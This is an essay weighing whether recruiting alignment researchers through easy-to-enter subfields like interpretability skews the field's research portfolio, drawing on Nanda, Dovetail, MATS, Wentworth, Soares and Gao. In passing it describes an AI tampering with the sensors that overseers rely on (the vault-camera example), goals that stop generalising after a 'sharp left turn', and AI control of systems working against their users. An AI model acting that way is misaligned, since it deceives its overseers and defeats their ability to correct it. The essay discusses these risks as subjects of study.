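# Does recruiting through tractable subfields distort the alignment research portfolio?

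## How newcomers enter alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. This is difficult because developers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody knows exactly what the model has learned or how it will act in situations unlike its training. Many researchers worry most about future systems that could pursue unintended goals too skilfully for people to stop them.

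Alignment research is a young field, and people enter it from machine learning, software engineering, mathematics, physics and philosophy. Many start in subfields where a beginner can get results quickly. Researchers disagree about whether this pattern harms the field. Their disagreement concerns a few subfields that differ considerably in what a newcomer needs to work in them.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* defines reverse engineering roughly as splitting a model into interacting parts, describing what each part computes, and checking that the parts have the effects the description implies. Alignment training uses the training process to change how a model behaves. In one common method, people compare pairs of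 answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Scalable oversight deals with tasks too hard for people to check directly. In one proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Evaluations measure what a model can do and tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Robustness research tries to keep a model safe when an attacker writes prompts to break its safeguards, or when its inputs are unlike its training data.

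Most alignment research consists of experiments on existing models and is called empirical alignment. Agent foundations is theoretical work on goals, agency and reasoning, and its researchers want results that will hold for very capable systems, including ones nobody has built yet. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), interpretability has the most papers of any safety subfield at the leading machine learning conferences, and agent foundations has very few.

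### Two first projects

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored dozens of newcomers. His *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) gives beginners an exercise called a happiness steering vector. At each layer, a language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations. The beginner has one model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them to a small model such as GPT-2 Small, and records the activations at a middle layer. Subtracting the sad average from the happy average gives the steering vector, a direction in the small model's internal space. The beginner adds this vector to the activations while the small model writes, then has another model rate how happy the text sounds. If the rating doesn't go up as expected, the beginner adds the vector at a different strength and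 tests again.

One example in agent foundations is Dovetail, a small research group that works only on mathematics. When Dovetail (2025) advertised for fellows, its list of possible projects included adapting a theorem from *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025). The theorem shows that any agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must hold enough information about its environment for an outsider to reconstruct that environment approximately, just by asking the agent to pursue various goals and watching what it does.

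In the proof, an outsider uses the agent's choices between bets to estimate the probability *p* that some action, in some state, leads to a particular next state. Each choice concerns *n* tries of that action. The agent opens with move A to bet that the next state will come up at most *k* times, or with move B to bet that it will come up more than *k* times. A capable agent bets on the likelier outcome. As *k* rises from 0 to *n*, the agent switches from B to A near *k* = *np*, so the switching point divided by *n* gives an estimate of *p*. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

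Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that never randomises and can see the full state of its environment. Santiago Cifuentes, who joined Dovetail as a fellow in November 2025, removed both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses the opening move that the agent chooses with probability greater than one half. The proof works as long as the agent succeeds more than half as often as the best possible agent would. Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the proof needs from doubly exponential in *n* to exponential in *n*. The paper contains definitions and proofs but no experiments.

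Cifuentes finished in about three months, which is quick for the subfield. An earlier group of four Dovetail fellows spent most of their three months getting up to speed. They wrote four explainers of existing work and two posts with small original results, but no papers, according to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. The group's leader, who wrote the retrospective, contrasts this with empirical projects, where people can form a hypothesis, train a small model, run an experiment and analyse it within three months, and often get a coherent paper even when the result is a surprise. The leader also thinks their own level of skill explains part of the shortfall.

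| | Interpretability, per Nanda | Agent foundations, per Dovetail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | At most a month of full-time work | About six weeks |
| First result | One to five days for a practice project | Usually more than ten weeks |
| Feedback | A new plot every few minutes, if experiments run fast | Discussion with mentors and colleagues, two to five meetings a week |
| Computing | A small model and modest hardware | None |

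The table somewhat overstates the gap, because building a steering vector repeats a known technique, while Dovetail's ten weeks refer to new results. A closer match for a practice project is probably an explainer, which an agent foundations fellow can also finish within a fellowship. The difference in feedback is harder to dismiss. A mathematician can check a proof, but much of the work in agent foundations is deciding what a term like "world model" should mean before there is anything to prove, and an experiment can't settle that in an afternoon. Computing for interpretability is also cheap mainly in the early steps. For full projects, MATS (2026), the largest fellowship programme in the field, gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing on top of a $5,000 stipend.

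### From first course to first job

People often begin with an introductory course that covers the alignment problem broadly, such as the one run by the training organisation BlueDot. They then study on their own, and this is when most first lean toward a subfield. They make that choice largely by themselves, using whatever material they can find.

Interpretability has a lot of introductory material. *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability* is largely an annotated guide to Callum McDougall's tutorials, which include exercises and solutions. Nanda also wrote a list of 200 open problems, and described the talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* as "in part an ad" for it, though the talk's main goal was to get people excited about the area. Agent foundations has less material for beginners. Dovetail concedes in its own advertisement that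 its work is difficult to explain concisely, and suggests reading its research wiki and then having a conversation.

A recent graduate commenting on Nanda's guide asked how long to spend choosing among subfields before learning the basics of one, since everything afterwards would depend on the choice. Nanda replied that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to explore, and that many people get stuck looking for the optimal thing to do and never do anything. This is sensible advice for one person, but if thousands of people follow it, the subfields that someone can sample in a weekend will get far more trials than the ones that take six weeks to understand. Nanda also tells readers who care about safety to look at more neglected areas, and names scalable oversight and AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users.

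A fellowship programme then offers a funded period of mentored research. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, and about 2,200 people applied. Applicants pick broad tracks, such as empirical or theory work, and later apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. The mentors rank the applicants. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026) reports that, of the 108 people who accepted a place, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Applicants' preferences clearly matter a lot, but at this stage they can choose only among streams that others have defined.

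The programme also shapes the outcome through the mentors it admits and the way it scores applicants. In summer 2026, research skills made up half of each applicant's score in MATS's empirical track. MATS counted those skills in full if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, at 85 percent if it was adjacent, and at 60 percent if it was distant. There are good reasons to prefer people who already know the work, but the rule also gives applicants an advantage in a subfield they tried during self-study, perhaps because it had good tutorials.

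Once a fellow has joined a stream, how the project is chosen depends on the mentor. In three of the summer 2026 streams at MATS, the subfield was fixed before the project, but the mentors chose projects differently. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream assigned the direction, while an AI control mentor offered several projects and accepted pitches. In an agent foundations stream, the mentor and fellows aimed to agree on a topic by the second week.

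Some routes into alignment research require less background than others. MATS describes its empirical track as its largest and as the most common way into technical AI safety research, and gives little weight there to formal education or seniority. For the theory track, MATS asks for serious mathematical maturity and warns that outputs usually take longer. In one cohort of Nanda's interpretability stream, five of the eight fellows had very little experience of the subfield, according to Nanda's call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025). The typical fellow in the stream still publishes a paper at a top machine learning conference. However, applicants first spend about 12 hours on a research problem, around 32 of them go on to a five-week trial, and roughly eight get the full fellowship. Because the fellows are so heavily selected, their record is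 better evidence of what talented newcomers can do in interpretability than of what average ones can.

The first paper matters because employers and funders have little else to judge a newcomer by. Nanda calls public research output the best credential for a career in the subfield, whether someone wants a job, a doctorate or an informal mentor. MATS fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and about 80 percent of those who applied in recent cohorts got one. By MATS's count, three quarters of the people who completed the programme before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency or security. Others apply for grants to support a career change. Funders also act much earlier, by deciding which programmes can exist. Dovetail expanded in 2025 because the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, gave it a grant. Its leader had turned applicants away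 from the earlier cohort and wished for more money to offer places.

### Tractability and ease of entry

People who want to do as much good as possible often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013 at what is now the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Owen Cotton-Barratt formalised it in 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses a version of it, described in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

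Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much progress an added unit of work brings, and 80,000 Hours takes a doubling of current effort as the unit. Neglectedness is how little work the problem already receives relative to its importance. In symbols, let *I* be the importance of a problem, *R* the number of people already working on it, and *p*(*R*) the share of the problem that they will solve. One more person then adds about *I* · *p*′(*R*), which splits into three factors:

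*I* · *p*′(*R*) = *I* × [*R* · *p*′(*R*)] × [1/*R*]

The marginal return, or the progress that one more researcher adds, is the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is the progress made per proportional increase in effort.

A made-up example shows how much the last factor can matter. Suppose two problems are equally important, and each doubling of effort solves another 10 percent of either one. An extra person then solves about 0.14 percent of a problem that 100 people already work on, but about 1.4 percent of one that ten people work on. The newcomer does about ten times as much good on the less crowded problem, even though the two are equally tractable. This assumes that returns diminish steadily, which 80,000 Hours considers the norm, though it allows that they might increase when very few people work on a problem.

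None of the three factors measures ease of entry, which is how soon a newcomer can produce visible results. Ease of entry often goes together with tractability, since fast experiments help both beginners and experts. But a visible result need not bring the problem closer to a solution. Nanda's example is a run of interpretability papers on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's activations into recognisable concepts. These papers made small improvements to the tool or tried it on one more task. Nanda co-wrote some of them, and by September 2025 considered the trend a fad from which little more could be learned. A subfield can also take months to learn and still let people make progress once they have learned it, as Cifuentes's theorem suggests, at least if one thinks that theorems of this kind help with alignment.

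Much of the dispute conflates these ideas, and an old joke has become shorthand for it. A drunk man who dropped his keys in the park searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that most people in AI safety are doing the same thing, working on problems because they are easy and not because humanity must solve them to survive. One reviewer of the post replied that much of this "streetlighting" is "correct prioritization by tractability".

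Both could be right about different projects. If a project only helps a researcher find something to publish, it offers ease of entry, and Wentworth's complaint holds. If it helps solve alignment, or makes harder problems possible to work on later, it is tractable, which is a good reason to work on it. In the streetlight joke we know where the keys are, but nobody knows which research will solve alignment, and people who disagree about streetlighting usually disagree about that as well.

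### What the answer depends on

Recruiting through subfields that are easy to enter distorts the research portfolio if it leads to a division of people, money and papers among subfields that yields less progress on alignment than another feasible division would. An uneven division is not enough to show distortion, since some subfields may deserve many more people than others. Judging which divisions are feasible also means accounting for people who would not have joined the field without an easy way in.

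Judging whether recruitment distorts the portfolio requires some idea of how researchers should be divided among problems, which depends on marginal returns that nobody can observe directly. It also requires knowing how they are actually divided, and published work gives a slanted picture of that. Arb Research, which compiles a review of the field, admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". The effect of recruitment also depends on what researchers do after they arrive. If they crowd into topics partly because others are doing so, small differences in ease of entry could grow into large differences in staffing. If they move on to harder or more neglected problems once they have some skill, an unbalanced intake might do little lasting harm. Even if they mostly stay put, funders, mentors and later arrivals might notice what is missing and correct the imbalance,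 though much would depend on how long that takes.

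## The case that easy entry points distort the field

John Wentworth, who does theoretical alignment research, made the best-known version of this case in December 2024. *The Field of AI Alignment* uses the streetlight joke to describe where researchers have ended up, but most of the post is about how they got there. Wentworth mainly argues that people who try easy problems keep working on them, and that people shy away from hard problems before trying them properly. Wentworth adds that AI companies favour the safety ideas that suit their plans.

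### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who have just joined a fellowship programme or won a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance (technical work that supports AI policy). Bob works on debate between AI systems, a form of scalable oversight. After a few months he has some toy results to show. Wentworth doesn't believe these results help with any problem likely to determine whether alignment succeeds. But Bob feels he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him.

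Alice could also have carried on until she burned out, or until her funders noticed, again correctly, that she had produced nothing. Nobody in the story is lazy or foolish, but funders can easily tell whether Bob is making progress on something and can hardly tell whether it improves humanity's chances of survival. If funders across the field face the same difficulty, most of the people left in it will be working on easy problems.

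An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. By the end of a first grant, a newcomer has a 10 percent chance of visible output on a hard problem and a 60 percent chance on an easy one, and only those with output stay. That leaves 5 people on hard problems and 30 on easy ones, so 86 percent of the survivors do easy work although the newcomers split evenly. More generally, if *E* people start on easy problems and *H* on hard ones, with chances of output *e* and *h*, the ratio of easy to hard work among those who stay is

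(*E*/*H*) × (*e*/*h*)

which here is 1 × 6.

This formula doesn't include importance, so easy problems would take over to the same degree whether they were worthless or the best problems available. Wentworth concedes that under the selection model the easy things might be the right things to focus on. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a process that ignores importance would produce the best division of researchers only by luck. Still, part of the gap between the 60 and 10 percent chances of output may reflect tractability. If so, a funder who rewards output is roughly following one of the three factors in marginal return and ignoring the other two, importance and neglectedness.

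The result also depends on what funders reward, and on where people go when they give up.

| What changes (all numbers invented) | Left on hard problems | Left on easy problems | Share doing easy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 30 | 86% |
| Funders wait longer, and the chances of output rise to 30% and 90% | 15 | 45 | 75% |
| Funders wait longer, but only easy problems benefit (10% and 90%) | 5 | 45 | 90% |
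| Funders also keep 40% of the people without output, for explaining well why they failed | 23 | 38 | 62% |
| Everyone who gives up on a hard problem tries an easy one | 5 | 57 | 92% |

Longer grants help if hard problems are slow to solve. If the problems are beyond most newcomers, longer grants give more of the easy projects time to finish and make the imbalance worse. Rewarding well-explained failure helps more in this example, because people on hard problems have 45 failures to explain and people on easy problems have only 20. It would keep someone like Alice, who learned a good deal in her few months. But funders would have to tell her apart from someone who had learned very little, which takes more expertise than looking for a paper.

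Wentworth gives no figures for the real chances, but several people who replied to *The Field of AI Alignment* recognised the pressure. One thought that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for longer than they should, and said they would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Another had spent months at a time on the hard version of the problem, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out each time. A third defended MATS but wished that some fellows could explore for a year or two without worrying about six-month grant timelines. These replies are decent evidence that the pressure exists, but they are a poor guide to how many people it drives away, because people who recognise themselves in an argument are probably the most likely to comment on it.

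### Carol

Selection can happen without anyone making a mistake, but Wentworth thinks many newcomers do make one, and illustrates it with a third imaginary researcher, Carol. She also begins with eliciting latent knowledge, and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. For example, after a theft, a system guarding a vault could feed the camera a picture of an intact vault. Its developers would see nothing wrong, so they couldn't use trial and error to train the behaviour away. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors at all. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the real problem, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns back to something easier.

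Wentworth describes Carol as "flinching away" from the harder problem first and finding reasons afterwards. She may introduce a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may call the easier version useful progress at the margin, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider whether the switch is justified, because the people around her act as though her work is useful.

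Flinching would add to the effect of selection. If 20 of the 50 people on hard problems in the first example turned to easy ones at the start, 3 people would be left on hard problems and 42, or 93 percent of those remaining, on easy ones. Flinching would also be harder to correct than selection. A longer grant might keep Alice going, but Carol would spend it on the easier problem.

The evidence for flinching is thin. Wentworth mentions a workshop where participants had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first try, and apparently they very reliably made convenient assumptions. One commenter doubted that flinching happens in alignment research. Another replied that it absolutely does, and that five years earlier people would more or less openly admit to avoiding the real problems because they were too difficult and people had to eat and have friends. But someone who gives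 that explanation has consciously made a career choice, which is closer to Alice's decision than to Carol's reflex.

The idea is also difficult to test. Wentworth holds that people who flinch can always find another rationalisation, so if Carol argues that the easier version is useful, her argument counts as a sign of flinching whether or not it is correct. Some researchers have presumably examined the difficult version of a problem closely and decided, for good reasons, to start with the easier one, and an outside observer could not tell them apart from Carol.

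Wentworth mainly blames recruitment for the flinching. He says most newcomers in recent years came through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and that these clubs drew typical science and engineering undergraduates. He believes most of them lack the technical background, which a postdoctoral physicist might have, to see a way into the hard problems. A commenter disputed the premise with figures from MATS, where undergraduates made up only about 20 percent of fellows in roughly the last four cohorts and about half of the people accepted were working professionals. This weakens Wentworth's explanation of why people flinch but barely affects the selection model, since a professional on a six-month grant needs visible results as much as Bob does.

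### What AI companies reward

Wentworth describes a special case of selection, in which an AI company chooses among theories of alignment. The head of an imaginary company wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is so difficult that racing is out of the question. Another has a view that might, on a generous reading, permit it. The company adopts the second view, and the version that spreads among its staff is more favourable to racing than the adviser intended. Wentworth calls the head Sam and the advisers Eliezer and Paul, names readers would have recognised as references to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

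Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how work at those two companies and Anthropic came to count as alignment research while it made AI systems more capable. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, justified scaling up language models partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger ones. Around 2021, a team there built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers its leader arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest, which persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly, but the company first had to create that assistant.

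Ngo saw some of this happen, and admits joining OpenAI largely for its prestige. But much of the history concerns other people's motives, and it is hard to know how quickly AI would have advanced without them. The pressure Ngo describes also differs from streetlighting, since WebGPT took serious engineering and appealed to the company because it was useful. So the history is good evidence that employers can distort a field's priorities, but weaker evidence that ease of entry does.

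### Whether the hard problems matter more

Selection and flinching distort the field only if more work on the neglected problems would be more valuable than more work on the popular ones. *The Field of AI Alignment* doesn't try to establish this. Wentworth takes it "as given" that most of the field is streetlighting, acknowledges that many people will disagree, and estimates that answering them all would take hundreds of pages. For supporting arguments, the post links to Wentworth's own series *Why Not Just…* and to an essay by Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pioneer of agent foundations.

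In that essay, *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Soares focuses on the "sharp left turn", a possible point at which an AI system's abilities start to carry over to many kinds of new situations but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough. Soares goes through about a dozen approaches to alignment and considers whether each would help with this problem if it worked as intended.

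One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares agrees that this would be valuable. But developers would first need a way to keep a very capable system aimed at any goal after the left turn, whether truth or something as simple as making diamonds. The plan relies on such a method without supplying one. Another plan is to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. A scientist might decode the visual system quite well, up to the primates, and then fail to understand what is happening when one species starts to reason about abstract mathematics.

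This second plan is meant to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Alice and Carol find too hard in Wentworth's stories. Wentworth uses it as an example of a hard problem, while Soares thinks this approach assumes the hard part away. Two critics who both believe the field avoids the hard problems can therefore disagree about whether a particular project avoids them.

Soares objects to the portfolio as a whole. Most newcomers, in Soares's experience, pursue research whose goals have little to do with the hard part of alignment, so it wouldn't help much even if it succeeded. In the formula for marginal return, the importance of such work is close to zero, and no amount of tractability can make up for that. As things stood in 2022, Soares predicted "death by problem not assailed". Soares would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches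 that did address the problem, even while expecting each one to fail.

This argument depends on the left turn happening. If good behaviour tends to carry over along with ability, several of the plans Soares rejects could work, and the shortage of people preparing for the left turn would matter much less. Soares also warns that the essay argues with imaginary versions of other researchers and probably misunderstands some of their plans. While writing it, Soares was slightly surprised by how many research directions addressed the problem, but still objected that they received only a small part of the field's working hours.

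Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) tries to connect importance with difficulty more directly in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. Benson-Tilsen holds that the most important problems tend to be "illegible", meaning that other people struggle to see what the problem is or whether anyone is making progress on it. Researchers who choose such problems are less likely to find funding, jobs, mentors and collaborators. If Benson-Tilsen is right, selection steers people away from the most important work, and Wentworth's concession is no longer very reassuring. Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on these problems, warns that the post states its advice without evidence. The pattern would be more plausible in an old field, where researchers had already solved the important problems that were easy to explain. Alignment is young enough that some of those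 may still be open.

A more radical argument is that progress on easy problems can do harm. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, starts from the premise that company leaders and governments will hold back an AI system while it has safety problems they can understand. If researchers solve those problems, the leaders will release the system with its less obvious problems unsolved. Work on a problem that everyone understands could then do more harm than good, because its main effect would be to bring the release forward. The argument is weaker if competition would lead companies to release their systems anyway, because solving the obvious problems would then make those systems safer without bringing their release forward by much.

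### Rockets and interpretability

Most of these critics write about easy or popular work in general, but *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, 2024) singles out interpretability. plex was surprised that the space race took 4.4 percent of the American federal budget at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. plex suspects that interpretability is popular partly because it too has a second use, letting companies see where their models are inefficient and build better ones. The post cites Hyena, a model design meant to process long inputs with less computation, whose developers used interpretability benchmarks to evaluate their designs.

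In a footnote, plex calls the effort going into interpretability "highly disproportionate to how promising it is". Much as Soares does, plex argues that methods that work on weaker systems will fail all at once when strongly goal-directed, superhuman ones appear. Interpretability could help to control moderately superhuman systems while they do alignment research for us, plex concedes, but plex sees no plans to change course when that time comes. The footnote estimates neither the effort nor the promise, so it gives readers who are more hopeful about interpretability little reason to agree.

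The comparison with rockets doesn't show that interpretability gets a disproportionate share either. Apollo did reach the Moon, whatever the government's other reasons for funding it. A commercial motive might explain why interpretability gets so much money without making it worse as alignment research, unless it helps companies more than it helps safety. plex does believe that interpretability could speed up dangerous AI development.

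In another footnote, which may matter more for recruitment, plex writes that people copy those who visibly do well. Interpretability researchers have money, confidence and a growing community, while the older, more philosophical kind of alignment researcher admits to not knowing what to do. Imitation would compound the effect of selection. If a second group of 100 newcomers in the first invented example split between easy and hard problems in the same proportions as the first group's survivors, about 97 percent of the second group's survivors would be doing easy work after another round of selection. In a later review of the post, plex noted two further explanations from commenters, both more closely related to easy entry than the rocket analogy is: interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs, and AI companies find it easy to evaluate.

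Several other critics partly exempt interpretability from their criticism. Soares wants humanity to put more effort into it but doubts that its current goals are ambitious enough. Ngo praises the early work of Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability team. In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth calls 90 percent of interpretability research poor but doesn't think the selection pressures there are too bad. Wentworth thinks interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

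The critics also don't agree that the missing people should work on agent foundations. Benson-Tilsen compares solving alignment to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, some interpretability research is like learning to grind stone, which could eventually lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations research is like pure mathematics, which would lead to calculus, but only after a very long time. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some other approach could work within 50 years, but doesn't know of anyone who has found it.

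## The case that following tractable problems is right

If nobody has found a workable approach to the hardest problems, sending more people to them may achieve very little. Several people who replied to Wentworth argue from this premise. They don't all admire the popular work, but they think newcomers are often right to begin where they can make progress.

### Problems that nobody can advance

The reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* who called much streetlighting correct prioritisation didn't explain why, but the reason follows from the formula for marginal return. If extra work on a problem brings no progress, the return is zero, however important or neglected the problem is. In Wentworth's own story, Alice correctly realises that she is getting nowhere with eliciting latent knowledge, so she is right to leave the problem, and her leaving doesn't slow progress on it.

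An ordinary difference in difficulty can't justify choosing an easy problem over a hard one that is far more important and neglected. Suppose the hard problem is 20 times as important, and 10 people work on it while 200 work on the easy one. If doubling the effort on the easy problem would solve another 10 percent of it, a newcomer does more good on the hard problem unless doubling the effort there would solve less than 0.025 percent of it. The hard problem would have to be more than 400 times less tractable, which is close to nobody having any idea how to proceed.

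Wentworth denies that things are this bad. In Wentworth's experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see immediately how to approach them, as did most of the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Their approaches may not lead to progress, but if Wentworth is right about these people, tractability depends on who does the work. A typical new fellow could be right to choose an easier problem while a physicist would be right to choose the harder one. The field's mistake would then be whom it recruits, not what its recruits choose to work on.

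People can also misjudge tractability in either direction. A few months without progress by one person is weak evidence about what twenty people could do in five years. One commenter made a similar complaint about Wentworth's low opinion of debate between AI systems. The commenter argued that worst-case objections don't rule out a method unless someone proves it can't work, and that researchers who stop at the first apparent obstacle may miss an untidy combination of methods that would have been good enough.

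### Guessing which work will matter

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who replied at length to Wentworth, doubts that people can recognise progress on a hard problem while it is happening. Gao cites the history of language models. Many older specialists in language and vision thought that neural networks only picked up surface patterns, and that making them bigger was therefore not progress towards real intelligence. Gao thinks this view was reasonable at the time, since the networks often failed at simple reasoning. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed when Kaplan and colleagues published their paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add data and computing power. Both turned out to be very important. Gao thinks interpretability may now be in the position GPT-2 was in, and could turn out to be what works or a dead end.

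Another reviewer of Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* disagrees that researchers must start from the final problem and work backwards. The reviewer thinks that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that the field should aim for a deep scientific understanding instead of treating alignment as one big problem to solve. The reviewer still found many parts of the post insightful, including the account of streetlighting.

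If nobody can plan alignment research from start to finish, quick feedback becomes more valuable, because researchers can at least find out when they have gone wrong. Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach to alignment, still warns that it is easy to fool oneself with philosophically beautiful ideas, and recommends testing them on a concrete model or experiment. Another commenter compared theoretical alignment work to string theory, which is mathematically beautiful but still disputed among physicists because they lack experiments to settle the question of its value.

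However, a researcher may learn little about alignment from feedback on an experiment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described supervising a paper on how tiny neural networks carry out a mathematical task called group composition. Nanda began with a hypothesis, found evidence for it and published it as correct. A second paper showed that the first had missed several important things, and a third found gaps in both. Nanda believes the third paper, but not with complete confidence. The feedback arguably worked, since later researchers caught the errors. But all three papers were about whether an explanation of a tiny network was accurate, and none of their experiments could show whether an accurate explanation would help align a much more capable system.

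Gao's history also benefits from hindsight. People were wrong to dismiss GPT-2, but they have presumably been right to dismiss many other approaches. Wentworth proposes judging work in advance by whether it is general enough to stay relevant after the rest of the problem has been solved and many other things have changed. Gao accepts something like this test but replies that nobody could have said at the time whether GPT-2 would pass it.

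Even if Gao is right, the present division of researchers may not be a good one. When nobody knows which approach will work, a field has reason to try many. Individual curiosity will produce that variety only if people are curious about different things, and newcomers who have all worked through the same tutorials may not be. The reviewer recommends curiosity only if a researcher's curiosity and taste are well developed, and most people choosing their first subfield have had little chance to develop either.

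### The few who do good work

Gao also thinks critics expect too much of the average project. Gao estimates that at least 90 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, contribute nothing to artificial general intelligence. Many of their authors are streetlighting, as Wentworth describes. AI has still advanced alarmingly fast, because a few people did work that mattered. Gao believes the same is true of almost every field, so a large amount of poor alignment research, and bad incentives that encourage it, don't show that the field is failing. Gao adds that they don't show it is succeeding either, since all of a field's work could be poor.

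Wentworth accepted that 90 percent of anything is poor, but said that in alignment the poor work also gets the most attention. Gao pointed out that this had been true of AI as well, where for a long time the most celebrated papers were not the ones that mattered. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because GPT-2's developers worked at OpenAI and could carry on without academics' approval. A newcomer who needs another grant in six months depends much more on what others in the field admire.

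The two of them then discussed particular lines of research, and this exposed a disagreement that no general argument about averages could settle. Gao named four that might be valuable:

- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how misalignment arises
- the study of why neural networks sometimes carry what they learned over to new situations and sometimes don't
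- reward models (systems that score an AI's behaviour during training) that stay accurate when an AI tries hard to exploit their mistakes
- scalable oversight.

Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI systems much smarter than people, at least in the forms anyone was pursuing, though some might help politically by demonstrating frightening behaviour. Wentworth made an exception for one theoretical approach to the second. Another commenter estimated that about 90 percent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem. This commenter mostly knew people at a few well-regarded organisations and expected researchers elsewhere to be worse, but sampling alone can hardly explain a gap this wide, so the two evidently have different standards for good work.

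If a few people do most of the important work, which subfields they join matters more than how many people each subfield has. But the number still affects whether a small subfield has any of them. Suppose one researcher in 20 does important work, whatever the subfield. A subfield of 400 people would have about 20 such researchers, and losing one would make little difference. A subfield of ten people would have about a 60 percent chance of having none. Gao's argument is therefore more reassuring about the quality of a large subfield than about the neglect of a small one.

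### Learning on solvable problems

Solvable problems can also be worth choosing for what people learn from them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda advises beginners in interpretability to do many tiny projects. If they discover after two weeks that a project was a bad idea, they have still succeeded, because the aim was to learn and a published result is a bonus. Nanda thinks that even people struggling to get into another subfield might benefit from learning some interpretability first. He mentions Cody Rushing, a former MATS fellow of his who now works full time on AI control at Redwood Research, though one example can't show how often this happens.

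Some people might never have entered the field by another route. Nanda believes that lots of interpretability researchers would otherwise not be doing safety work, and thinks he may be one of them. It makes little sense to count these people as a loss to scalable oversight, since they wouldn't have worked on it anyway. In the same answer, though, Nanda says that a bias towards one subfield leads to systematically bad allocation of resources. Interpretability could easily bring some people into the field while drawing others away from neglected parts of it. Nanda doesn't estimate how many people are in each group.

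A commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* suspected that people choose interpretability because it also prepares them for ordinary machine learning jobs. If so, some of them may leave safety once they are trained. Another commenter asked whether people who already had machine learning experience instead choose interpretability because it suits them. In that case, the subfield contributed less to their skills, although it may still have brought them into safety.

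It is also unclear whether the training prepares anyone for the problems Wentworth cares about. Nanda calls interpretability a very shallow field, meaning that newcomers need few concepts to engage with the latest papers. The mathematics he has found useful is mostly linear algebra and the basics of probability, information theory and multidimensional optimisation. Wentworth thinks people usually start on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they have studied elsewhere and borrowing the tools. That takes broad technical knowledge, and after trying to train people, he concluded that there is no substitute for years of technical study. If he is right, a newcomer could become excellent at interpretability experiments and still not know how to start on the harder problems.

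A commenter who disputed the emphasis on physics thought a willingness to remain confused was scarcer. Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Nanda's fellows often produce a conference paper within three or four months, which is probably good training for most empirical work but gives them little practice at going years without results.

### Nanda's middle position

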